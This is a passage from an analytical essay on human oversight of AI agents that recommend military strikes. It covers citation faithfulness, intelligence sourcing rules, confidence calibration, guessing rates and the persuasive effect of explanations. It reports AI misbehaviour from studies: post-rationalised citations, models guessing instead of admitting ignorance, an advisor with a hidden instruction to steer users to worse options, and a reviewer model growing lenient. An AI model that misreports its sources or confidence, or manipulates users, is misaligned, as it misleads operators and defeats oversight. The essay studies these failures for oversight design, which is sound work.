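Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and estimated in 2024 that it affected up to 57 per cent of citations.

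*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control that the earlier experiment lacked. A small Qwen model answered questions from five passages, giving one citation per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

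The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The control was important for interpreting another version of the test, in which the researchers altered passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages 79 to 90 per cent of the time after the change, but it had cited all of them before.

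Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful, and one agent's were slightly less faithful. A developer's evidence that its agent answers accurately therefore doesn't show that the agent cites the sources it used.

The researchers concede that their test can be interpreted another way. The altered cartoon summary really does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. The test establishes more firmly that citations can depend on matching words. An officer who checks such a citation will find those words and feel reassured. Intelligence reports often repeat one another's phrases, so an agent could easily cite a copy instead of the original.

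Removing a document tests its influence more directly. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) asked a small model whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two documents out of ten. The researchers then removed each document in turn and ran the model again. By their measure, seven uncited documents influenced the answer, and one of the cited documents did not.

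This is a single example, and the measure is crude because it mostly counts changed words. It averaged 0.97 out of 1 across the ten documents, so removing almost any one of them changed nearly all the wording. That could reflect unstable phrasing more than hidden evidence. A targeting unit could avoid the problem by recording only whether the recommendation changed from a strike to surveillance.

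### What is different about intelligence

An intelligence report can support a claim and still be unreliable. Many Western armed forces grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true, while a report graded F6 is one whose source and information cannot be judged. If each report describes men unloading long crates, each supports the sentence "a local source saw men unloading long crates" equally well. Citation precision is therefore the same whichever report is cited, and if the rationale omits the grades, the officer cannot tell the two apart.

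Several reports may also have one origin, even when every citation is correct. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a building holds rockets, and that a report of rockets is four times as likely if they are there as if they are not. Three independent reports should raise her estimate to 94 per cent. If all three repeat the same informant's story, they count as one report, and her estimate should be 50 per cent.

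The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, issued rules for these problems in January 2015, titled *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. They require analysts to cite the most original suitable source and to describe factors that affect its quality, such as age, possible deception, bias and access to the facts. They also strongly encourage a summary of which sources matter most to the key judgments, and which corroborate or conflict with one another. AI agents can break the rule about original sources in a new way. Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the documents.

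The directive goes further than the usual measures of citation quality. It requires a citation whenever a specific judgment "depends on a source", so citations must show what influenced the judgment as well as what supports it. The definition of a source includes databases and data records, and analysts must add a description when a source's information is much older than its publication date. A human analyst who relied on the warehouse entry in a product covered by these rules would have had to cite it, and a proper description would have warned readers that the information might be out of date.

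However, the rules may not help the targeting officer. They apply to types of analytic product that the agencies designate, and an agent's recommendation inside a military headquarters may not be one. For urgent or unit-level operations, the directive also allows analysts to send out a product and add the full sourcing up to 30 days later, when the warehouse could already have been destroyed.

Secrecy also limits what an operator can check. The directive lets analysts leave details out of a citation if including them would raise the product's classification, provided that someone with the right access can still find the source. An operator without that access can see that the agent cites a report but cannot check its contents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring traceability by the share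 of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence. An agent could score 100 per cent on this measure even if its operator lacked clearance to read half of that evidence.

If the agent could use only sources its operator may read, the operator could open every source it cites, but the agent could miss a secret report that a target building is now a clinic. It might be better to let the agent use the secret report and have a cleared colleague check the citation before a strike.

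### Davidovic's argument about selected evidence

Even with perfect citations, the operator would still rely on evidence that the agent selected. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that this selection makes some military uses of agents incompatible with human judgment. Her main concern is data fusion, the combining of reports and sensor feeds into one picture of the battlefield.

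She points out that an agent doing this work decides which sensors to task, when it has enough data and when to consult a human. It also interprets what it finds. If a radar detects a vehicle moving at 45 mph and a camera detects one moving at 38, the agent may conclude that they are the same vehicle.

Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must be part of the ordinary explanation of why something happened. In her view, a strike hits one target instead of another mainly because of the operation's aims and the data that identified the target. If an LLM-based agent chose and interpreted that data, the person who approves the strike contributes too little to the explanation. She writes that "reasoning over a subset of data chosen by an LLM-based agent" is not human judgment in any substantive sense.

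Her example is a prosecutor who relies on a police officer. The officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person, and the main explanation is the officer's omission, not her signature on the papers.

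One reply is that human analysts filter evidence too. No commander reads every intercept, and in Davidovic's own example a person does the filtering. If relying on someone else's selection of evidence ruled out judgment, commanders would rarely have exercised it.

Davidovic could answer that the police officer's judgment still explains the prosecutor's mistake. A court can ask him why he withheld the video, and punish him. If an agent had left it out, nobody's judgment would explain the mistake. This is a good answer about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the prosecutor understands her case any better when a human misleads her than when an agent does.

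Human analysts also work under rules about what they may leave out. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require them to acknowledge significant contrary information, assess plausible alternatives and separate evidence from assumptions. Analysts sometimes break these rules, but when they follow them, a commander who reads their report learns the main evidence against its conclusions. An armed force could similarly require an agent to list the contrary evidence it found and the evidence it rejected.

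Such a list would have prevented the prosecutor's mistake if it had included the video, even with a note that the police officer thought it unreliable. The prosecutor could have watched the video and judged its reliability herself.

A list of evidence that the agent rejected or considered contrary would not have helped the warehouse officer, because the database entry agreed with the three reports and the agent did neither. Deciding what counts as contrary requires interpretation, so a list that the agent writes has the weakness that Davidovic describes. The harness's log of everything the agent retrieved avoids this weakness because recording it takes no interpretation. Faizan and Alharthi propose a record of this kind, though they warn that users may treat a detailed audit trail as proof that the answer is correct.

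A complete record of what the agent retrieved still omits whatever its searches missed. The harness could show the agent's search terms and how many results it did not open. An officer could then at least notice that the agent never searched for the freight company. But such logs are long, and ODNI tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists.

How well such a record answers Davidovic therefore depends on the task. The warehouse recommendation rested on four items. If the harness sorted them by age, the entry that nobody had updated for more than a year would probably come first, and the officer could weigh the same evidence as the agent. But an agent that fuses thousands of sensor readings makes too many choices like the one about the vehicle's speed for anyone to review. Davidovic expects that people could oversee such an agent only with the help of another AI system, which would also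 have to interpret the evidence.

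## What a stated confidence level tells an operator

An officer with no time to read a log of the agent's searches may look instead at the last line of the rationale, "85 per cent confidence". The figure looks like a measurement, but its meaning depends on how the software produced it, which the screen may not show.

### Where the figure comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it chooses one, and software can turn these probabilities into a confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities of the letters A to D and scaling them to add up to 1. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence figure.

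Token probabilities measure how strongly the context points the model towards an answer. In the warehouse case, the database entry would raise the probability of "strike" even if the entry was out of date. Wording also affects the probabilities, because "strike the warehouse" and "attack the storage building" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. If the model reasons at length first, that reasoning may already have determined the answer, so the probability of the final word is close to 1 even if the evidence was weak.

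Another method is to run the agent repeatedly and count how often it makes the same recommendation. If 17 of 20 runs recommend a strike, the agreement is 85 per cent. This measures consistency, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time will score 100 per cent. If the stale entry led 45 of 50 runs to recommend striking the warehouse, the officer would see 90 per cent confidence in a wrong recommendation. If all the runs start from the same retrieved documents, comparing them can't show that the search missed something. Repeating every step, including the search, multiplies the computation needed and may take too long.

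The easiest way to get a confidence level is to have the model write a number, which is probably where the warehouse figure came from. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, in this case after 300 words in favour of a strike. According to research that Steyvers and colleagues review, written figures can be well calibrated for short factual answers, and prompting the model to check its reasoning step by step improves them. But written figures have generally been less accurate than those taken from token probabilities.

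A developer who has many past recommendations with known outcomes can also train a separate model, an estimator, to predict which recommendations will turn out right. The estimator can use information that the rationale leaves out, such as the age of the oldest record the agent retrieved, so it could learn that old site records often lead to errors. Outcomes are hard to get, however, because a targeting unit may never find out what was in a building. The estimator also learns the weaknesses of one agent in one theatre, so it may keep predicting the old model's mistakes after the unit replaces the agent's model.

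### Calibration and its limits

A confidence figure is well calibrated if recommendations marked 90 per cent turn out right about 90 per cent of the time, those marked 70 per cent about 70 per cent of the time, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the recommendations into bands by stated confidence, then adds up over all the bands:

expected calibration error = sum of (share of cases in the band) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

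Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations. It assigns a confidence of 90 per cent to 60 of them, and 48 of those are right. It assigns 70 per cent to the other 40, and 28 of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 76% | | 0.06 |

The error of 0.06 means stated confidence was off by six percentage points on average. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. An agent that gave the first 60 recommendations a confidence of 70 per cent would also have an error of 0.06, but it would be too cautious. That is usually less dangerous when the agent is recommending strikes.

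Wide bands can hide errors altogether. If an agent states 90 per cent confidence in half its cases and 70 per cent in the other half, and is right 80 per cent of the time in each half, the error is 0.10. An evaluator who put all the cases into one band would find that average confidence and accuracy were both 80 per cent, and would report no error. Small samples are also a problem. With only 40 cases in the lower band, the measured accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about seven points, so the perfect match there could easily be luck.

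A perfectly calibrated agent can also give confidence levels that are useless to an operator. The agent in the table was right 76 times in 100. If it had written "76 per cent" under every recommendation, its calibration error would have been 0, but an officer with time to check ten of them could not have used the figures to choose which ten. For that, she needs figures that are higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones.

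An operator also can't infer much about an unusual case from good calibration, because calibration is a property of a group of cases. The hypothetical agent was right in 95 per cent of its test cases, but in only 25 per cent of those with stale site records. If it had marked every recommendation "95 per cent", its labels would have been perfectly calibrated across the whole test but far too high for buildings with stale records.

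Evaluators can measure calibration separately for cases with stale records, but only if they have thought of stale records and collected enough examples. The rarer the circumstances, the less likely evaluators are to have done either.

### How often current models guess

An agent that lacks the information to answer could report that instead of giving a figure, but models differ widely in how often they do. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not how often it is wrong overall.

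The following rates come from Artificial Analysis' benchmark page and from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
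| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A more knowledgeable model isn't necessarily less likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21 per cent of questions it failed to answer correctly, was therefore about 57 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reports that Carbon had a higher guessing rate than Argon, although Carbon is Google's newer and more capable model.

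Hallucination rates also change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra looks like a partial reversal, but the firm removed some of the easier questions in October, so the two Astra figures may not be comparable. The term "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's own rate for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 per cent and later 2 per cent. A procurement officer who compared one company's 2 per cent with another's 50 might be comparing different quantities.

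Models guess partly because of how people grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that tests which don't penalise wrong answers encourage guessing. On such a test, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 marks on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. The firm's own test gives one mark for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.6 marks on average, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The threshold for a strike should be much higher. If hitting the wrong building is nine times as bad as hitting the right one is good, the agent should recommend a strike only when its chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

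These rates don't transfer directly to a targeting agent. The questions test what a model remembers, whereas the warehouse agent worked from documents it had retrieved. A model may also mark a guess as uncertain. The rates are still a reason for caution about gaps in the evidence. If no report mentions who now rents the warehouse, a model that tends to guess may be more likely to name a tenant than to write that it found nothing.

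### What readers think the model knows

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a model's explanations how uncertain it is. In their first experiment, 122 people read questions along with a model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

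The researchers scored both the models' internal confidence and the readers' estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
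| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The software could therefore have warned readers about many of the wrong answers, but the explanations gave little such warning. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, which readers had no particular reason to expect.

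In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths, which began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave the answer and the degree of certainty but no reasons. The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the shortest.

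The warehouse rationale is 300 words long. If officers react as these readers did, its length alone may make the recommendation seem more certain, whatever confidence figure it ends with. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) points out that a language model can vary how persuasive an explanation is independently of the model's own confidence.

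Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about the cause: training that rewards convincing explanations, and a model's tendency to support an answer it has already given. Either can also make a rationale unfaithful.

The same experiment suggests a remedy, which is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence. When the researchers selected only cases where the two matched, for instance "I am not sure" where the token probability was low, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. An "I am not sure" that matches the model's confidence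 would similarly be most useful to an officer who can do something about the uncertainty, such as sending a drone.

The models in these experiments are old, the readers were members of the public, and nothing was at stake. Expertise might help, but readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers about it.

### Whether uncertainty figures improve decisions

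Better evidence that confidence figures can improve decisions comes from a study of an older kind of AI, led from the US Army's research laboratory. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people make predictions about individuals, such as whether a student would pass a course or a borrower was a good credit risk. One group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a display of its uncertainty.

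The prediction alone greatly improved people's accuracy. The uncertainty display added a small gain, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). People who saw it were also more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Few individuals outperformed the AI, but the number rose from 2 of 150 with the prediction alone to 7 of 148 with the uncertainty display. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display used a needle or dots, or whether it showed a single value or a range. Designers would therefore do better to work on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate than on how it is displayed.

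In this study, the researchers estimated the AI's uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each person's data, running the AI on all of them, and looking at how much its predictions varied. They checked these estimates against known outcomes before showing them to anyone, which wouldn't be possible in a war. They write that the method would be "reckless and naive" without known outcomes, and they do not intend it for deployment. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which could help them judge how useful the display was, but targeting officers seldom get such feedback.

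The experiment shows that good uncertainty figures can help people a little, but not whether the figure in the warehouse rationale is good. Marusich and colleagues expect poorly calibrated figures to do harm.

### What "85 per cent" refers to

Before the officer asks whether the figure is accurate, she has to know what it is about. "85 per cent confidence" at the end of the warehouse rationale could be the probability of any of these:

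- the building holds rockets now
- the records and reports about it are up to date
- no civilians will be inside at the time of the strike
- striking is the right decision

An agent's stated confidence can differ widely from the probability an operator needs. Suppose the agent says 85 per cent, meaning the chance of rockets if the site record is current. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the record is current, and a 20 per cent chance of rockets if it isn't, the overall chance of rockets is about 66 per cent (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.2). If 85 per cent is instead the overall chance of rockets, and there is an independent 80 per cent chance that the building will be free of civilians, the chance of rockets and no civilians is 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.8).

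Whether to strike is a separate question, which depends on how much harm the rockets could do, who lives nearby and whether the attack could wait until a drone has checked the warehouse. A commander might reasonably attack at 60 per cent if the rockets were about to hit a town, and refuse at 95 per cent if the warehouse stood beside a hospital. If the agent's 85 per cent were read as confidence that striking is right, no later discovery would settle whether the figure was correct.

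The meaning of a confidence figure depends on what evaluators calibrated it against. If they compared recommendations with what inspectors later found in buildings, 85 per cent is the chance that a building contains rockets. If they compared them with the decisions of experienced staff officers, it is the chance that such officers would have agreed, which they might do because they had read the same stale record. If nobody made any comparison, the number has no established meaning. The rationale is unlikely to include this information, so an officer could reasonably ask for it in training.

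ODNI's analytic standards avoid some of the confusion by requiring American intelligence analysts to state how likely an event is separately from how confident they are in the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment. The standards define likelihood phrases by ranges, so "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might mistake one for the other.

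Two people can give the same probability with very different levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Someone asked which of two unknown factions controls a village, with no reports from there, might also answer 50 per cent, but with very low confidence. One reliable report from the village would change the second estimate, while one more coin toss would hardly affect the first.

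The warehouse assessment, written this way, might read: "The building very likely holds rockets. Confidence in this judgment is low, because it depends on a site record that nobody has updated for more than a year." The first sentence gives the earlier figure in words. From the second, the officer learns what the recommendation is based on and what could change it, and she could ask someone to check who rents the building.

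An agent told to follow the convention might not write that second sentence. It could just as easily write "confidence is high, because three independent reports agree" and again omit the database entry. If the interface showed the age of every record the agent retrieved, the officer would at least have a reason to question that claim.

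## How explanations sway people when the recommendation is wrong

Showing the age of a record helps only if the officer reacts to it. Researchers have studied such reactions by giving people recommendations that are sometimes wrong, with and without a written explanation, and counting how often people follow them. Most participants have been civilians.

### A bare prediction and three styles of explanation

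The US Army's research laboratory, which led the experiment on uncertainty displays, has also tested written explanations. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online, and each made 20 decisions. Half of the participants judged whether a student would pass a course, and the other half judged whether someone earned more than a set income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. A quarter saw only this, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

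The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did change how often people followed the model (p = 0.03). Only the neutral explanation significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. The extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put some readers off, and people who read it took much longer to decide. The warehouse rationale's sober tone makes it most like the neutral explanation, so armed forces can't expect to solve the problem by telling agents to avoid persuasive language.

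Relying more on a model that is right about 70 per cent of the time should improve accuracy unless people also follow more of its mistakes, as the operator did in the hypothetical test of 100 recommendations. That seems to have happened here, since reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm the result. They also found that 30.0 per cent of people were more accurate than the model when given the bare prediction, compared with 31.2 per cent with neutral explanations, 22.5 per cent with mild persuasion and 23.8 per cent with extreme persuasion. Each group had 80 people, so the largest gap was seven people, and the difference was not significant.

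### Evaluators in a real competition

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested explanations on people doing a real job. MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs, had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 entries to a global health competition. They decided whether each entry should advance, working unaided, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with both its recommendation and its reasons.

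Much of the influence came from the recommendation itself. According to a summary by the company Okoone, evaluators agreed with GPT-4's advice 54 per cent of the time when they could not see it and about 75 per cent of the time when they could, whether or not it came with reasons. Reasons mattered for one kind of advice, recommendations to fail an entry on a criterion that called for opinion. Evaluators followed these 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4 gave reasons. Reasons made no significant difference on criteria that evaluators could check against facts. Experts and non-experts reacted alike.

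The team's two versions of the paper differ on decision quality. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. The 2026 revision, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports an improvement only when the AI gave no reasons. In both versions, adding reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions.

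Wright also reports that the reasons led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The evaluators made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, as judged by the panel. Nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded.

### Why an explanation persuades

People who write clearly about a subject often know it well, so readers may treat fluency as evidence that the content is right. This inference is unreliable for language models, which can write just as fluently when they are wrong.

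Shaw and Nave (2026) attribute what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's judgment as their own, to fluency. In their first experiment, people solved logic puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer, either alone or with a chatbot (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Across all their experiments, the 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. But comparing people with and without a chatbot can't separate the effect of its explanations from the effect of its answers.

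A better test is to give people an explanation with no useful content. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was larger.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to AI explanations, using language models instead of people as the readers. The models judged how accurate forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right explanation, and 3.90 with an explanation of a different week's forecast. The increase with the mismatched explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and neither explanation significantly improved the accuracy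 of the models' judgments.

In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the data behind some of the forecasts, for example by making consumption in the preceding weeks look low in winter. The explanations described the corrupted data accurately but didn't mention that it was odd. This resembles the warehouse case, except that the warehouse rationale leaves out the bad record altogether. The models then had to say which forecasts were reliable.

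| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts called reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts called reliable | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| d' | 1.12 | 1.08 |

With explanations, the models caught 15 per cent of the corrupted forecasts, compared with 30 per cent without them. The explanations mostly made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable. Lukassen and colleagues describe the drop as a reduced ability to flag unreliable predictions, but d', which measures how well a judge separates good cases from bad ones, hardly changes when calculated from their percentages.

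The researchers acknowledge that results from language models are only indirect evidence about people. The results are more direct evidence about a different safeguard, in which a second model reviews the first one's recommendations. If the second model reads the rationale before it judges, it may also become too lenient.

Readers may also take an explanation as a sign of competence, since someone who can give reasons seems to have thought about the problem. In a pilot study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025) looked for this effect on trust. They had 263 civilians without medical training decide which casualty to treat first, then rate their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had faced a similar choice.

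Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it had chosen as they had; their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high (p = 0.02). Withholding its explanation seemed to lower trust, but this could have been chance (p = 0.10). The paper's statistical tests do not support its suggestion that explanations work best on people who already agree. The scenarios had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust was justified.

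### Persuasion in either direction

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI can also persuade people when it is wrong. Danry and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

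People may not notice when advice has harmed them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people facing everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work. Some consulted an AI advisor with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, which multiplied their odds of preferring one by roughly five to eight. Yet 76 to 87 per cent of participants called these advisors helpful, depending on the advisor and the type of decision, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for a neutral advisor. An armed force that surveyed its operators for satisfaction could therefore miss an agent that an enemy had tampered with.

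An agent can sway people this way with honest arguments. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced data analysts work with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. At several points the analysts had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and on the analytical decisions the analysts chose it 86 per cent of the time.

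More than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result is a problem for anyone investigating a bad strike. When asked why she approved it, the warehouse officer might sincerely give the agent's reasons as her own.

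### The cost of checking

People may also accept explanations because checking takes effort. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, c the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

p × c × L > k

Suppose that checking an office report takes ten minutes and catches half of all errors, and that each missed error takes 200 minutes to fix. If one report in five is wrong, a check saves 20 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. A sensible clerk would skip the check if only one report in fifty were wrong, because it would save just two minutes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the resulting problem for employers, which is that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become harder and more expensive as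 the system becomes more reliable.

In targeting, the loss L is so large that a useful check is nearly always worthwhile. But most of that loss falls on the people in the building, while the officer who checks loses time and may face an impatient commander.

A persuasive rationale lowers her estimate of p without changing the actual chance of an error. It can also direct her to the wrong check. For example, opening the three cited reports feels thorough but cannot reveal the stale database entry. The 2026 revision of the MIT Solve study gives a similar explanation for why evaluators made fewer productive overrides. Wright quotes its statement that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

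### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can improve decisions if it lowers k or raises c. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the way out. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is quick. When the mazes were hard, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. When the mazes were easy, explanations helped little, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route.

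The MIT Solve results fit this account. Reasons made evaluators more likely to follow a recommendation on matters of opinion, where they had nothing to check, but not on matters of fact. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds overrode it more often, especially if it came with reasons. This doesn't prove that the reasons helped, since evaluators who already had doubts may have looked more closely.

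Explanations can also help someone who has information the AI lacks. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. In a secondary experiment, explanations improved participants' accuracy when the explanations complemented their private information. Suppose the warehouse officer has heard from a patrol that a freight company uses the building. If the rationale mentions a site record that lists a rocket unit there, she can see that the record conflicts with the patrol's report. Otherwise, she may assume that the agent already has the patrol's information and still has grounds to recommend a strike.

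Chan found that people undervalued these explanations and sometimes avoided them. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on loan repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, which looks like deliberate ignorance. A headquarters that rewards officers for the number of targets they clear could create the same incentive.

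Another favourable result comes from explanations that, unlike the warehouse rationale, are based on a measurement of what influenced the model. Martens and colleagues (2025, reviewed by Marusich and colleagues) had a language model turn Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, into short stories. People who read the stories tended to score much higher on an objective test of how well they understood the model's reasoning than people who saw the raw values, but they agreed with the model about as often. Similar texts did not make readers in the electricity experiment more accurate, but those readers could already see the Shapley values.

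A simpler alternative is to replace the explanation with a confidence figure. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses a study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of a model's mistakes when they saw its explanations and 37.5 per cent when they saw only its confidence. The differences among the study's four forms of support were not quite significant (p = 0.055), so this is not strong evidence against explanations. The researchers first published the work under a title about a "Persuasion Paradox", but in August 2026 they revised it to conclude that no single form of support works for every task.

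### Designs that make people think first

An interface can have people make their own decision before it shows them the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion, and found that they reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a procurement office that chose the interface its testers liked best might reject the most effective one.

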